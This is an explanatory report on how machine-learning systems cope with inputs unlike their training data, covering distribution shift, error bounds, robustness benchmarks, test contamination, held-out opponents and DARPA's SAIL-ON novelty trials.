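# How AI systems handle tactics and situations unlike anything in their training data

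## What it means for a situation to lie outside the training data

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from mail that people have marked as junk, a chess network from millions of positions paired with good moves, and a language model from a large amount of text. Such systems can become very good at handling new cases like their examples, but they are less reliable on inputs that would rarely or never appear among such examples. Researchers call these *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs.

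A new disease or a broken sensor can produce an input unlike the training data by accident, and an opponent can produce one on purpose. Generals, hackers and chess players all gain by doing what the other side has not prepared for, and a system prepared only with past examples is an obvious target. The programme summary for *SAIL-ON*, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023, contrasts AI systems' excellence at games with rigid rules, such as chess and Go, with their poor adaptation to an adversary's surprise actions. Much of the research since then has examined whether a system can handle an unprecedented case by reasoning from concepts when it cannot rely on resemblance to past cases.

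### Learning means making an average small

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Write w for the weights and f_w(x) for the output on an input x. Each training example pairs an input xᵢ with a right answer yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ measures how far the output is from that answer. Training adjusts w to make a sum small, which Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, write in essentially this form:

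L(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)) + a penalty on large weights

Training reduces a network's average error over its training examples. The *training distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs appeared during training, determines how much each kind of input counts in that average. If a certain kind of position appears once in a million examples, it supplies about a millionth of the terms, so the network can be badly wrong there while its average error barely rises, and errors on positions that never appear don't affect the average at all.

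Statistical theory guarantees that, given enough examples, a system's average error on its training set will be close to its average error on new inputs, provided the new inputs come from the same distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) points out that most machine-learning research, theoretical and empirical, relies on this assumption. Without it, many functions fit the same examples equally well but give different outputs everywhere else, and the system's design determines which one it learns. Extrapolation is "always underdetermined by data" (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021, *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*). In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that learned to spot abnormal lungs from scans made before 2019. It may miss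 the abnormalities of COVID-19 because its training set had none, and its accuracy on the older scans is a poor guide to whether it will.

An input can be rare in the training distribution, or it can lie outside the distribution's *support*, the set of inputs with probability greater than zero. This definition doesn't work for continuous quantities such as speed or distance, because any exact value has probability zero. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, therefore include a point in the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability.

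Chess allows an unusually clean test of how a model handles positions outside the support of its training distribution. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights on about half a billion positions, each labelled with the move the chess engine Stockfish rated best. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions in which one side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions occur in real games when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece, but they had probability zero in this network's training distribution, as did starting positions with the back rank shuffled.

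The network chose a legal move every time on familiar boards, on 97% of the boards with surplus pieces, on 96 to 97% of the shuffled starts, and on 90% of some artificial boards crowded with up to fifteen white knights. Its choice matched Stockfish's top move less often, on 56% of familiar test boards, 23% of shuffled starts and 2% of the crowded boards. Part of the drop on shuffled starts comes from the measure, because an opening position offers many good moves. The network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time there, against 94% on familiar boards and 14% on the crowded boards. The network therefore still followed the rules of movement on most unfamiliar boards, but its ability to choose good moves carried over only partly or hardly at all, depending on how strange the board was. Knowing that a situation had zero probability in training is not enough to predict how well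 a system will handle it.

### Kinds of shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Here p(x) is the probability of an input, p(y) is the probability that a given answer is the right one, and p(y|x) is the probability of that answer given the input. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that learned from one group of people and now serves someone new. With a few invented details, this example can illustrate a change in each probability.

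- **Changed inputs** (covariate shift). The new user gets mail from other senders and in another language, but would call the same messages spam. Here p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not.
- **Changed frequencies of outcomes** (label shift). The user's address has leaked, and nine messages in ten are junk where it used to be three in ten. Here p(y) changes, while junk looks the way junk always did.
- **A changed relation between input and right answer** (concept shift). The user works in advertising and wants the promotions that everyone else throws away. Here p(y|x) changes.
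- **A wholly new category** (open-set label shift). Forged invoices begin to arrive, and they belong in a folder that did not exist when the filter was learning.

The definitions of label shift and concept shift here follow *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) treats the last kind formally, assuming that the known classes look as they did before and that one extra class appears only in the new data. Usage varies a good deal. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), uses "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, so anyone comparing results has to check how each paper defines its terms.

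The distinction matters in a contest. If an enemy attacks from an unexpected side, the inputs change, and more varied training examples would have helped. A feint changes the relation between inputs and outcomes, because movements that used to precede an attack no longer do. The old examples then do harm, and adding more of them makes the system more confident in its wrong predictions.

### The limit of reweighting old examples

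If the new situation is a different mixture of familiar things, old data can still serve. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each old example by the ratio p_new(x)/p_old(x). An input that has become twice as common counts double. The method works because the old probability cancels:

Σ p_old(x) · [p_new(x)/p_old(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p_new(x) · loss(x)

The cancellation requires p_old(x) to be above zero wherever p_new(x) is. Where p_old(x) = 0, the ratio divides by zero, and there are no old examples to reweight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four cases based on the supports, the regions where each distribution is above zero: the old and new supports may coincide, the old may contain the new, the new may contain the old, or the two may partly overlap. Reweighting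 gives the correct average loss when the old support covers the new one. When the new support extends beyond the old, the reweighted average is strictly below the true one for every classifier, because it leaves out a region where the loss is positive.

Their illustration is a square divided into four smaller squares. The old data fill only the two on the left, and the new data fill all four. Suppose (the percentages are invented) that a classifier errs on 2% of inputs on the left and 60% on the right. If the new data are spread evenly, its true error on them is 31%. Reweighting gives each old example a weight of one half, so the estimated error falls from 2% to 1% even though the true error has risen.

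When Fang and colleagues ran the method on two such layouts, it performed well on one and failed completely on the other. Where it performed well, the boundary learned on the left happened to extend correctly to the right. Their remedy is to add labelled examples from the uncovered region, and in this demonstration one example per square was enough. Those examples are easy to get in most applications, but a defender who meets a tactic for the first time has none.

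The problem also arises when p_old(x) is very small but not zero. An input whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten gets a weight of 100,000, so the result depends on whichever few old examples of it happen to exist.

### A bound on the error

How bad can things get? Ben-David and colleagues gave the classic answer for systems that sort inputs into two classes. For any classifier h that the system could learn,

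error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ

The full theorem has a further term for the uncertainty of finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The divergence d measures how differently the old and new inputs can affect the classifiers available to the system. Any two of those classifiers disagree with each other on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It ignores differences in the data that don't change how often any two available classifiers disagree. Researchers can estimate d from the inputs alone, without knowing the right answers. In practice, they approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the divergence is small.

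The remaining term, λ, is the sum of the errors that the classifier h* makes on the old and new data, where h* is the single classifier with the lowest such sum. If λ is large, no single classifier does well on both, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the old data alone cannot be expected to produce good results on the new data.

The proof combines three inequalities. The error of h on new data is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the old data by at most ½d. Their rate of disagreement on the old data is at most the sum of their errors on it.

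Suppose a system has a 2% error on old data, the divergence is 0.6, and the joint error is 1% (say 0.4% on the old data and 0.6% on the new). The bound is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.33, so the system will err on at most 33% of new inputs. Its actual error may be much lower. Nearly all of the bound comes from the divergence, and better performance on old data cannot bring it below 31%. When old and new inputs do not overlap at all, and the family of classifiers is rich enough to separate them, the divergence approaches 2 and the bound passes 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything about the error.

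Measuring λ requires right answers for the new inputs, which are missing, so a small λ is an assumption that old and new inputs obey some common rule. Later theorists replaced λ with a direct measure of how much the right answer changes between the old situation and the new one. Chen and Xia show that this measure breaks down outside the old support. If an input could never have occurred before, its "old" right answer can take any value without contradicting anything, so the bound is loose and can't be estimated from samples. They instead match new inputs with nearby old ones and compare the right answers within each pair. The matching method, entropic optimal transport, looks for pairs with the smallest total distance. This comparison stays well defined even when the old and new inputs don't overlap. The bound then depends on how far apart the pairs are, how steeply the system's output can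 change over that distance, and how much the right answers differ. Estimating that last quantity again requires labelled examples from the new situation. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss, so nearby positions may have quite different right answers, which makes the bound larger.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

The theory so far assumes that nature supplies new data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the classifier and picks the test inputs, and they find two obstacles to any guarantee. First, the right answers for inputs far from every training example may be impossible to predict. Second, an adversary who finds a single error can submit it repeatedly. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time on its training distribution still fails on one input in a thousand, and the adversary can send nothing but that input. Its average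 accuracy on past inputs is therefore a poor measure of how well it will perform against an adversary.

They get around this by letting the system decline to answer on suspicious inputs. They prove that a system given a batch of unlabelled test inputs to examine can make few errors on the new inputs while refusing few ordinary ones. This suits a filter for images or medical scans, but not a player in a game, who has to move when it is their turn.

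An opponent in a game can change what a system sees only by acting in the shared world. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed that this can be enough to defeat the system. It used simulated contests between two robots, one of which, the victim, followed a fixed *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an agent chooses its next action. The researchers trained the other robot, the adversary, solely to beat that victim. The adversary won by creating natural but unfamiliar observations, without becoming a strong player in general, and the activity inside the victim's network differed markedly from its activity against normal opponents. Later attacks on superhuman Go programs also stayed within the rules of the game.

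A string of ordinary moves can also lead to an extraordinary position. Promoting a pawn to a queen is routine in chess, but doing it twice with the first queen still on the board produces a position that was absent from the training data of Mészáros and colleagues' network. A system's own actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations in the same way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, study programs that learn by imitating an expert, for example at steering a car in a racing game. Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. After one mistake it may enter a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to imitate and may keep making mistakes until the run ends. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most about Tε, and that mistake can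 lead to up to T more, which gives up to about T²ε mistakes per run on average. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100, the program would average 0.1 mistakes per run if it stayed in familiar states, but could average as many as ten in the worst case.

Ross and colleagues also propose a remedy. They let the program act, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, add those answers to the training set, and repeat. If the expert can recover quickly from a slip, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. This method covers the states that the program reaches through its own errors. But an opponent also influences which states the program reaches, and an opponent who was absent from training may lead it into states that the training set doesn't cover.

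### New to whom

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, stress that something is novel only relative to some memory, model or experience. If an agent's model of the world sets the maximum range of a missile at 50 km, a missile that flies 51 km is technically new to the agent but probably unimportant. Any claim that a system handled something new therefore needs to specify whose experience it was absent from.

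The three-queen boards were new to the chess network but not to its designers, who had deliberately removed them from the training data. Recorded games contain millions of them. In NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, the planners themselves were surprised, though anti-aircraft guns and missiles had been around for decades. According to Chadwick and colleagues, the allies had not expected such steady and well-equipped troops, such heavy reliance on surface-to-air missiles and anti-aircraft guns, which forced aircraft to fly higher, or missile crews who controlled their radar emissions. The lung damage caused by COVID-19 was new to the classifiers, to the people who built them and to medicine. Success on inputs that are new only to the system is good evidence of generalisation, but weaker evidence about the other two cases, because the designers may have shaped the system, knowingly or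 not, with the test in mind.

Research on SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) tried to close that gap. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a violation of implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world, including other agents. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) adds that the change had to be unknown to both the agent and its designer, and that the programme put a firewall between the teams who built agents and the teams who tested them. This report uses *novelty* in that stricter sense: a change in the world or in an opponent that the training data did not cover and the designers did not anticipate. The evaluators who invented the SAIL-ON novelties still knew about them, and few of these novelties would have been historically unprecedented.

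The programme also sorted novelties by which part of the world changes. Holder and colleagues give the final version of this hierarchy, with a chess example for each of its eight types.

| Group | Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| | Agents | Entities with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening |
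| | Actions | The behaviour of an outside agent | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relations between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| | Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Elements independent of any particular entity | Every three turns, all pieces advance one square |
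| | Goals | What an outside agent is trying to achieve | A win requires capturing one piece of each type |
| | Events | Series of changes that no agent directly willed | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A new opening by the opponent is an "agent" novelty, and the shuffled starting positions of the chess experiment resemble the "relations" example. The types are not listed in order of difficulty. A new opening changes none of the game's rules, but it could still be the hardest novelty on the list if the opponent has prepared it well.

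The types overlap more than the table suggests. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, write that the types were meant to be mutually exclusive, but Chadwick and colleagues found that some novelties fit more than one. Chadwick and colleagues applied an earlier version, in which "environment" was still called "rules", to a simulated mission where a fighter jet has to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. A longer missile range counts as an agent novelty, and a launcher that stops guarding the store and hunts the jet counts as a goal novelty. A launcher that becomes mobile counts as an action novelty, and also as an interaction novelty if it moves to close in on the jet. When the missile range increased in their example, the agent did not notice the change or replan,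 and it kept sending aircraft that the launchers destroyed.

### Pattern recognition and conceptual reasoning

That agent had a plan that resembled its past successes. Whether it could have done better depends on whether it was capable of conceptual reasoning or only pattern recognition. *Pattern recognition* means answering a case by its resemblance to training examples. *Conceptual reasoning* means applying a rule, cause or abstract feature that holds even when the case looks unfamiliar. The two usually give the same answer on ordinary inputs, so high accuracy on those inputs cannot reveal which one a system is using. The difference shows on inputs where resemblance to training examples suggests one answer and the rule gives another.

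Dasgupta and colleagues built a small experiment on this idea, using made-up category names. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle each called a "fep". The learner must then name a green circle. Since a fep can have either shape, a learner who looks for a rule concludes that colour determines the name and answers "dax". A learner who goes by overall resemblance has no clear answer, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. People typically follow the rule. In a simplified numerical version of the task, linear models behaved like pure rule-followers, while a method that predicts from similarity to stored examples went by resemblance. Neural networks fell in between, and the larger ones leaned further towards resemblance. Dasgupta and colleagues treat rule-following and resemblance as ends of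 a continuum, which fits these results better than a sharp division would.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, test whether a language model does arithmetic or continues a surface pattern. They give it three solved addition and subtraction problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and then ask for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8. They ran this and similar tests on snapshots of OLMo3-32B, an open model, saved during its training. It gave the arithmetical answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout.

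These are deliberately simple problems given to partly trained models, and the swings may not be as large in finished products. But the results make it hard to maintain that a given system is simply a pattern-matcher or a reasoner. The same network did both at nearby points in its training, and a snapshot that followed the rule on one set of questions often failed to follow it on another, though less often in larger models.

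Relying on resemblance to training examples can also be useful, because some answers follow no rule. English forms "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but a system that used only rules would say "goed" instead of "went". Farné and colleagues analyse an idealised version of this problem, in which a rule generates most of the training answers and the rest are random facts. They find that a single network with enough spare capacity can recover the rule and recall the facts at the same time, and that the penalty on large weights shifts the balance between the two.

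Applying a rule does not guarantee a right answer in a new situation either. Suppose the missile launchers in all of the jet's training missions had a range of exactly 50 km. The rules "stay 50 km away from a launcher" and "stay out of the missile's range" would both fit every mission. If the range then grows to 60 km, the first rule gets the jet shot down, while the second saves it if the agent can work out the new range. The agent could not have learned to prefer the second rule from any number of the old missions, so that preference has to come from somewhere else, such as what the designers built in or what the agent learned about missiles in other settings.

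## How performance outside the training data is measured

Both missile rules score perfectly on the old missions, so testing an agent on more of those missions would not show which rule it had learned. Evaluators have to test on something they held back from training, and the meaning of a good score depends on what they choose. They may hold back data from one hospital, a year's worth of new problems, an opponent or a change to the rules of a game.

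### Re-collected test sets and held-out domains

The mildest method is to recreate an existing test set with new examples. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, long the standard test of image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They used the same website as the original, chose photographs from a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

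One suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test set. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. In fact models with higher scores tended to lose less, and the ranking hardly changed. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by closely copying the procedure used for the original. A model that scores 70% on the original set should reach about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% should reach about 68.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images, which got in despite their care. For the best model, the drop was about as large as the accuracy gain the field had made in five years. The new photographs show the same kinds of object as the old ones, so the results are weak evidence of how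 models handle anything stranger.

A harder test is to hold out a whole *domain*, a group of examples with a common origin. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) contains ten datasets of this sort. In one, a model trained to spot tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% at the new hospital. Other datasets hold out images from particular wildlife cameras or satellite images from later years.

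A drop like this can occur because the new domain is unfamiliar or because it is harder. Wheat plants, for example, are harder to count where they grow close together, whatever the model was trained on. Where possible, Koh and colleagues separate the two causes by training a second model partly on data from the new domain and testing both models there. On wheat, the second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so unfamiliarity accounts for most or all of that gap. They chose datasets on which standard models performed much worse after the shift, and left out several real shifts that did little harm. WILDS is therefore good evidence that natural shifts can hurt performance, but it doesn't show how often they do.

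Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested methods designed to improve performance on unfamiliar domains. Their testbed, DomainBed, leaves out one domain at a time, trains a network on the rest, and tests it on the one left out. With PACS, a dataset of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, a network might train on the first three and be tested on the sketches. Across 45,900 networks trained under equal conditions, ordinary training, which just minimises the average error, matched or beat the specialised methods. A 2026 retrospective, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing. The specialised methods now perform slightly better than ordinary training. In the comparison in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*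 (2026), ordinary training averages 83.8% on PACS and the best method 87.3%.

Part of the earlier confusion came from an easily overlooked leak of information about the hidden domain. Researchers have to choose the settings of a training run, such as how large its steps are. If they choose the settings that do best on the hidden domain, they have used that domain to build the system. They can avoid this by hiding each training domain in turn and keeping the settings that do best on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this method assumes the training domains and the test domain are all drawn from one larger distribution of domains. That assumption may be reasonable for hospitals, but it is a poor one for an opponent, who can pick the domain after seeing how the system behaves.

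Methods also rank differently from one test to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared several image tests built around misleading cues and found that results on two of them, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated. Methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so a good score on a single held-out domain is weak evidence that a method handles unfamiliar inputs in general.

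### Accuracy on the line

The error bound in the previous section allows almost any accuracy on new data once the new inputs differ enough from the old ones. Measured results are much more regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a line. The fitted line explained 99.6% of the variation for the re-collected ImageNet and 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

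The lines are straight only when accuracy is plotted on a stretched scale. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a raw plot must bend near the top. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point along a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, a step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as a step from 50% to 51%.

Changing a network's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but almost never off it. Older methods lay on the same line, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training examples and answer each new case by copying the answer of the most similar one. Because these classifiers only match patterns, a system's good accuracy on mildly shifted data is not evidence of conceptual reasoning.

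The line does give a fairer way to compare systems. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new data, but only because it started higher. They define *effective robustness* as the height above the line:

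ρ = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on old data)

where β gives the accuracy on new data that standard models with the same old accuracy reach. Taking the ImageNet line above as β, the first model should score 68.6% on the new data and beats that by 6.4 points. The second should score 79.7% and falls short by 3.7.

A change that makes a model worse on familiar data can lift it above the line, so Taori and colleagues also report the plain change in accuracy. For example, networks made resistant to tiny malicious alterations of an image scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test with neighbouring video frames, but typical ones were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without the protection.

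In tests of 204 models, robustness to artificial blur and noise carried over poorly to natural shifts in the data. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. For example, one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse on shifted data than its accuracy on the standard test predicted.

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate on new data too, and the relation is often close to a straight line. But Miller and colleagues found no such line on the hospital slides, where models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that the relation can also reverse. When some training labels are wrong and a misleading cue is available, such as a colour that usually goes with a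 digit, models that fit the training data better can do worse on new data. Stopping training before the network fitted the wrong labels restored the usual relation.

The flaw became apparent with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet. Its accuracy on unfamiliar images was far above the trend line for models trained on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that changing only the size of the training set does not change effective robustness, which ruled out size as the reason. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was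 the familiar test, but the ranking reversed when YFCC was.

A model can beat the line's prediction because the "familiar" test is not really familiar to it. It does worse on that test, so the line predicts a low score on the new data. When Shi and colleagues predicted the new accuracy from both tests together, most of the apparent advantage disappeared. In a parallel comparison on small images, one group's average lead shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. Their correction requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can only be used when that data is known.

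### When the training data is much of the internet

Anyone could check what ImageNet contained, but nobody can easily show that a given item was absent from a training set covering a large part of the internet. ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and compression flaws, used to count as out of distribution because ImageNet held few such pictures, but the web is full of them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows whether a model generalises or has seen the distortions before. They devised six new distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers on them. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), tests that hold out domains are also no longer hard enough for large models such as CLIP, possibly because the test images were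 in the training data.

*OODBench* (2026) estimates how much its test images overlap with models' training data. It takes unusual images from COCO, a public photo collection, and compares them with the training data of openly published models. It concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models have an overlap of no more than 5%. Applying this result to a model with a secret training set is an extrapolation.

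Training data often contains test material, which is called *contamination*. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found levels of up to 91.8% on popular multilingual tests. It also describes how new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories and forums, where the next round of data collection picks them up. Developers try to filter test items out of their training text by looking for shared strings of words, but this method catches only copies.

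In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training passages that contain what is needed to solve a test item but are worded differently. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, contained a function that looked different but did the same job. To find such cases, the researchers converted the test items and about 260 GB of training data into numerical vectors, so that passages with similar meanings lay close together. A second language model then judged which of the closest passages for each item were duplicates.

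Every MBPP problem and 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, had at least one duplicate. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the filters combined removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether such passages raise scores by training a small version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, although the model had seen no duplicates of the second half. Passages that were close in topic but not duplicates made almost no difference. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, accuracy on the second half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles did not improve. That comparison is weak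 because the model was barely above chance on the puzzles to begin with, but scores on related tests for two other benchmarks also mostly failed to improve.

The gains extended to test items with no duplicate in the training set, so memorisation alone does not explain them. The model had learned something about how the test's problems are built, but this is well short of the general reasoning that such tests are meant to measure.

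### Fresh tests and secret tests

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by what it takes to prevent it.

| Kind | What reaches the model | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, perhaps reworded | Keeping the items secret |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | Checking sources, or writing items that combine several |
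| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | Asking about matters still unresolved when data collection ended |
| Distributional | Many other problems on the same pattern | Changing names, numbers and details, or generating new items |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Cutting off access to answers and reading the transcripts |

A secret test, such as the unpublished puzzles of ARC-AGI, keeps its questions out of a model's training data, but the material used to write the questions may still be there. For example, if doctors write a private test of clinical genetics from case reports published on the web, a model can answer by recalling the reports.

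Another precaution is to use problems that appeared after the model's training cut-off, the date its data collection ended. Contest problems are popular for this because new ones come out regularly. A new contest can't have been in the training data, but it may closely resemble earlier contests. Angulo and colleagues give the example of newly written word problems on which models score well until someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing a set of such changes before the test, scoring the model on the original and altered problems, and publishing the difference. A large gap suggests that the model relies on the familiar pattern. Using new problems also gives no protection if the model can search the web during the test and the answers are already online.

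New tests also have to be replaced regularly, because each new model has a later training cut-off and may have seen the old items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classes this renewal as prevention that needs constant upkeep. The same survey compares four ways of detecting contamination after the fact and finds that none covers every kind. Detection is also getting harder. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training a model on human feedback after its main training can erase the statistical traces that some detectors look for.

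Readers can seldom judge contamination from published scores. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 41 evaluation documents, none of which addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the audit's more detailed percentages deserve little weight.

The chess experiment used the cleanest solution, in which the researchers removed every board with surplus pieces before training. Spiesberger and colleagues write that nobody has yet tried a true hold-out for language models, with the separation between training and test data checked against open data.

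### Held-out opponents

A game-playing system can be tested against opponents held back during its development. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used a simulated contest at sea in which two teams of three try to capture each other's flag. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program that controls one team, and an evaluation procedure kept the better versions. Five opponents were available during this process. Five others, all written by hand, were used only to measure progress, not to choose programs. Each program played 20 games against every opponent.

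One method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78.0% of its games against opponents it had seen and 34.2% against opponents it had not. The researchers' own method, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents and gives extra weight to whichever opponent is hardest to beat. It won 74.3% against familiar opponents and 61.7% against unfamiliar ones, so testing on familiar opponents alone would make ShinkaEvolve look better.

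The unseen opponents may have been stronger, which could explain part of either drop. But both methods faced the same ten opponents, so opponent strength alone doesn't easily explain why one method lost 44 points and the other 13. The comparison is limited because each figure averages only three runs and FAMOU used more computation. FAMOU also had a harder test outside the laboratory, in a competition against other teams' programs, where it came first in the matches on physical hardware and third in simulation.

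The study also shows that such measurements can be unreliable. Scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games. The results also depended on which opponents were in the pool, because strength in games like this is not *transitive*, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A third method, OpenEvolve, scored lower overall than ShinkaEvolve against the ten opponents but beat it when the two played each other. An untested opponent may therefore do far better against a program than the opponent's record against others suggests.

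*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in the video game *Horizon Forbidden West*, whose heroine fights animal-like machines. The agents trained against 19 kinds of machine, always one at a time. The evaluators then tested them against three kinds absent from training, and against pairs that combined two difficult kinds from training.

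| Enemy | In training? | Share of fights won |
|---|---|---|
| One Thunderjaw | Yes | 75% |
| One Specter Prime | Yes | 93% |
| Stormbird | No | 89% |
| Tremortusk | No | 88% |
| Dreadwing | No | 95% |
| Two Thunderjaws | Only singly | 23% |
| Two Specter Primes | Only singly | 33% |

The agents beat the Dreadwing more often than they beat a familiar Thunderjaw, even though the Dreadwing flies and no machine in the training set did. They did far worse against two of a familiar enemy than against one unfamiliar enemy, partly because two enemies are harder for anyone to fight. Capobianco and colleagues compare results against pairs only with results against single enemies, not with those of an agent that had practised on pairs, so they can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity as the wheat comparison does. The machines are also characters in a finished game and don't adapt their tactics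 to the agent.

### The SAIL-ON procedure

In all of these designs, the system stays fixed during the test, and its designers usually know what kind of surprise to expect. SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on novelty, set out to change both by using a firewall to keep designers from preparing for a particular novelty and by letting agents keep learning during the test. The settings included Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, a game in which players catapult birds at structures. By the end, each agent had to face all eight types of novelty in three such domains and in a military one.

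Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe a trial step by step:

1. The agent trains on ordinary versions of the task.
2. The trial opens with more ordinary versions, one after another. The agent doesn't know how many there will be.
3. At some point the evaluators introduce the novelty without announcing it, and every later version contains it.
4. After each version, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that the world has changed.
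5. The evaluators reset the agent and begin another trial, so that nothing it learned carries over.

A *baseline* agent, a good conventional system with no mechanism for handling novelty, runs the same trials. Without it, a drop in the score could just mean the task had become harder.

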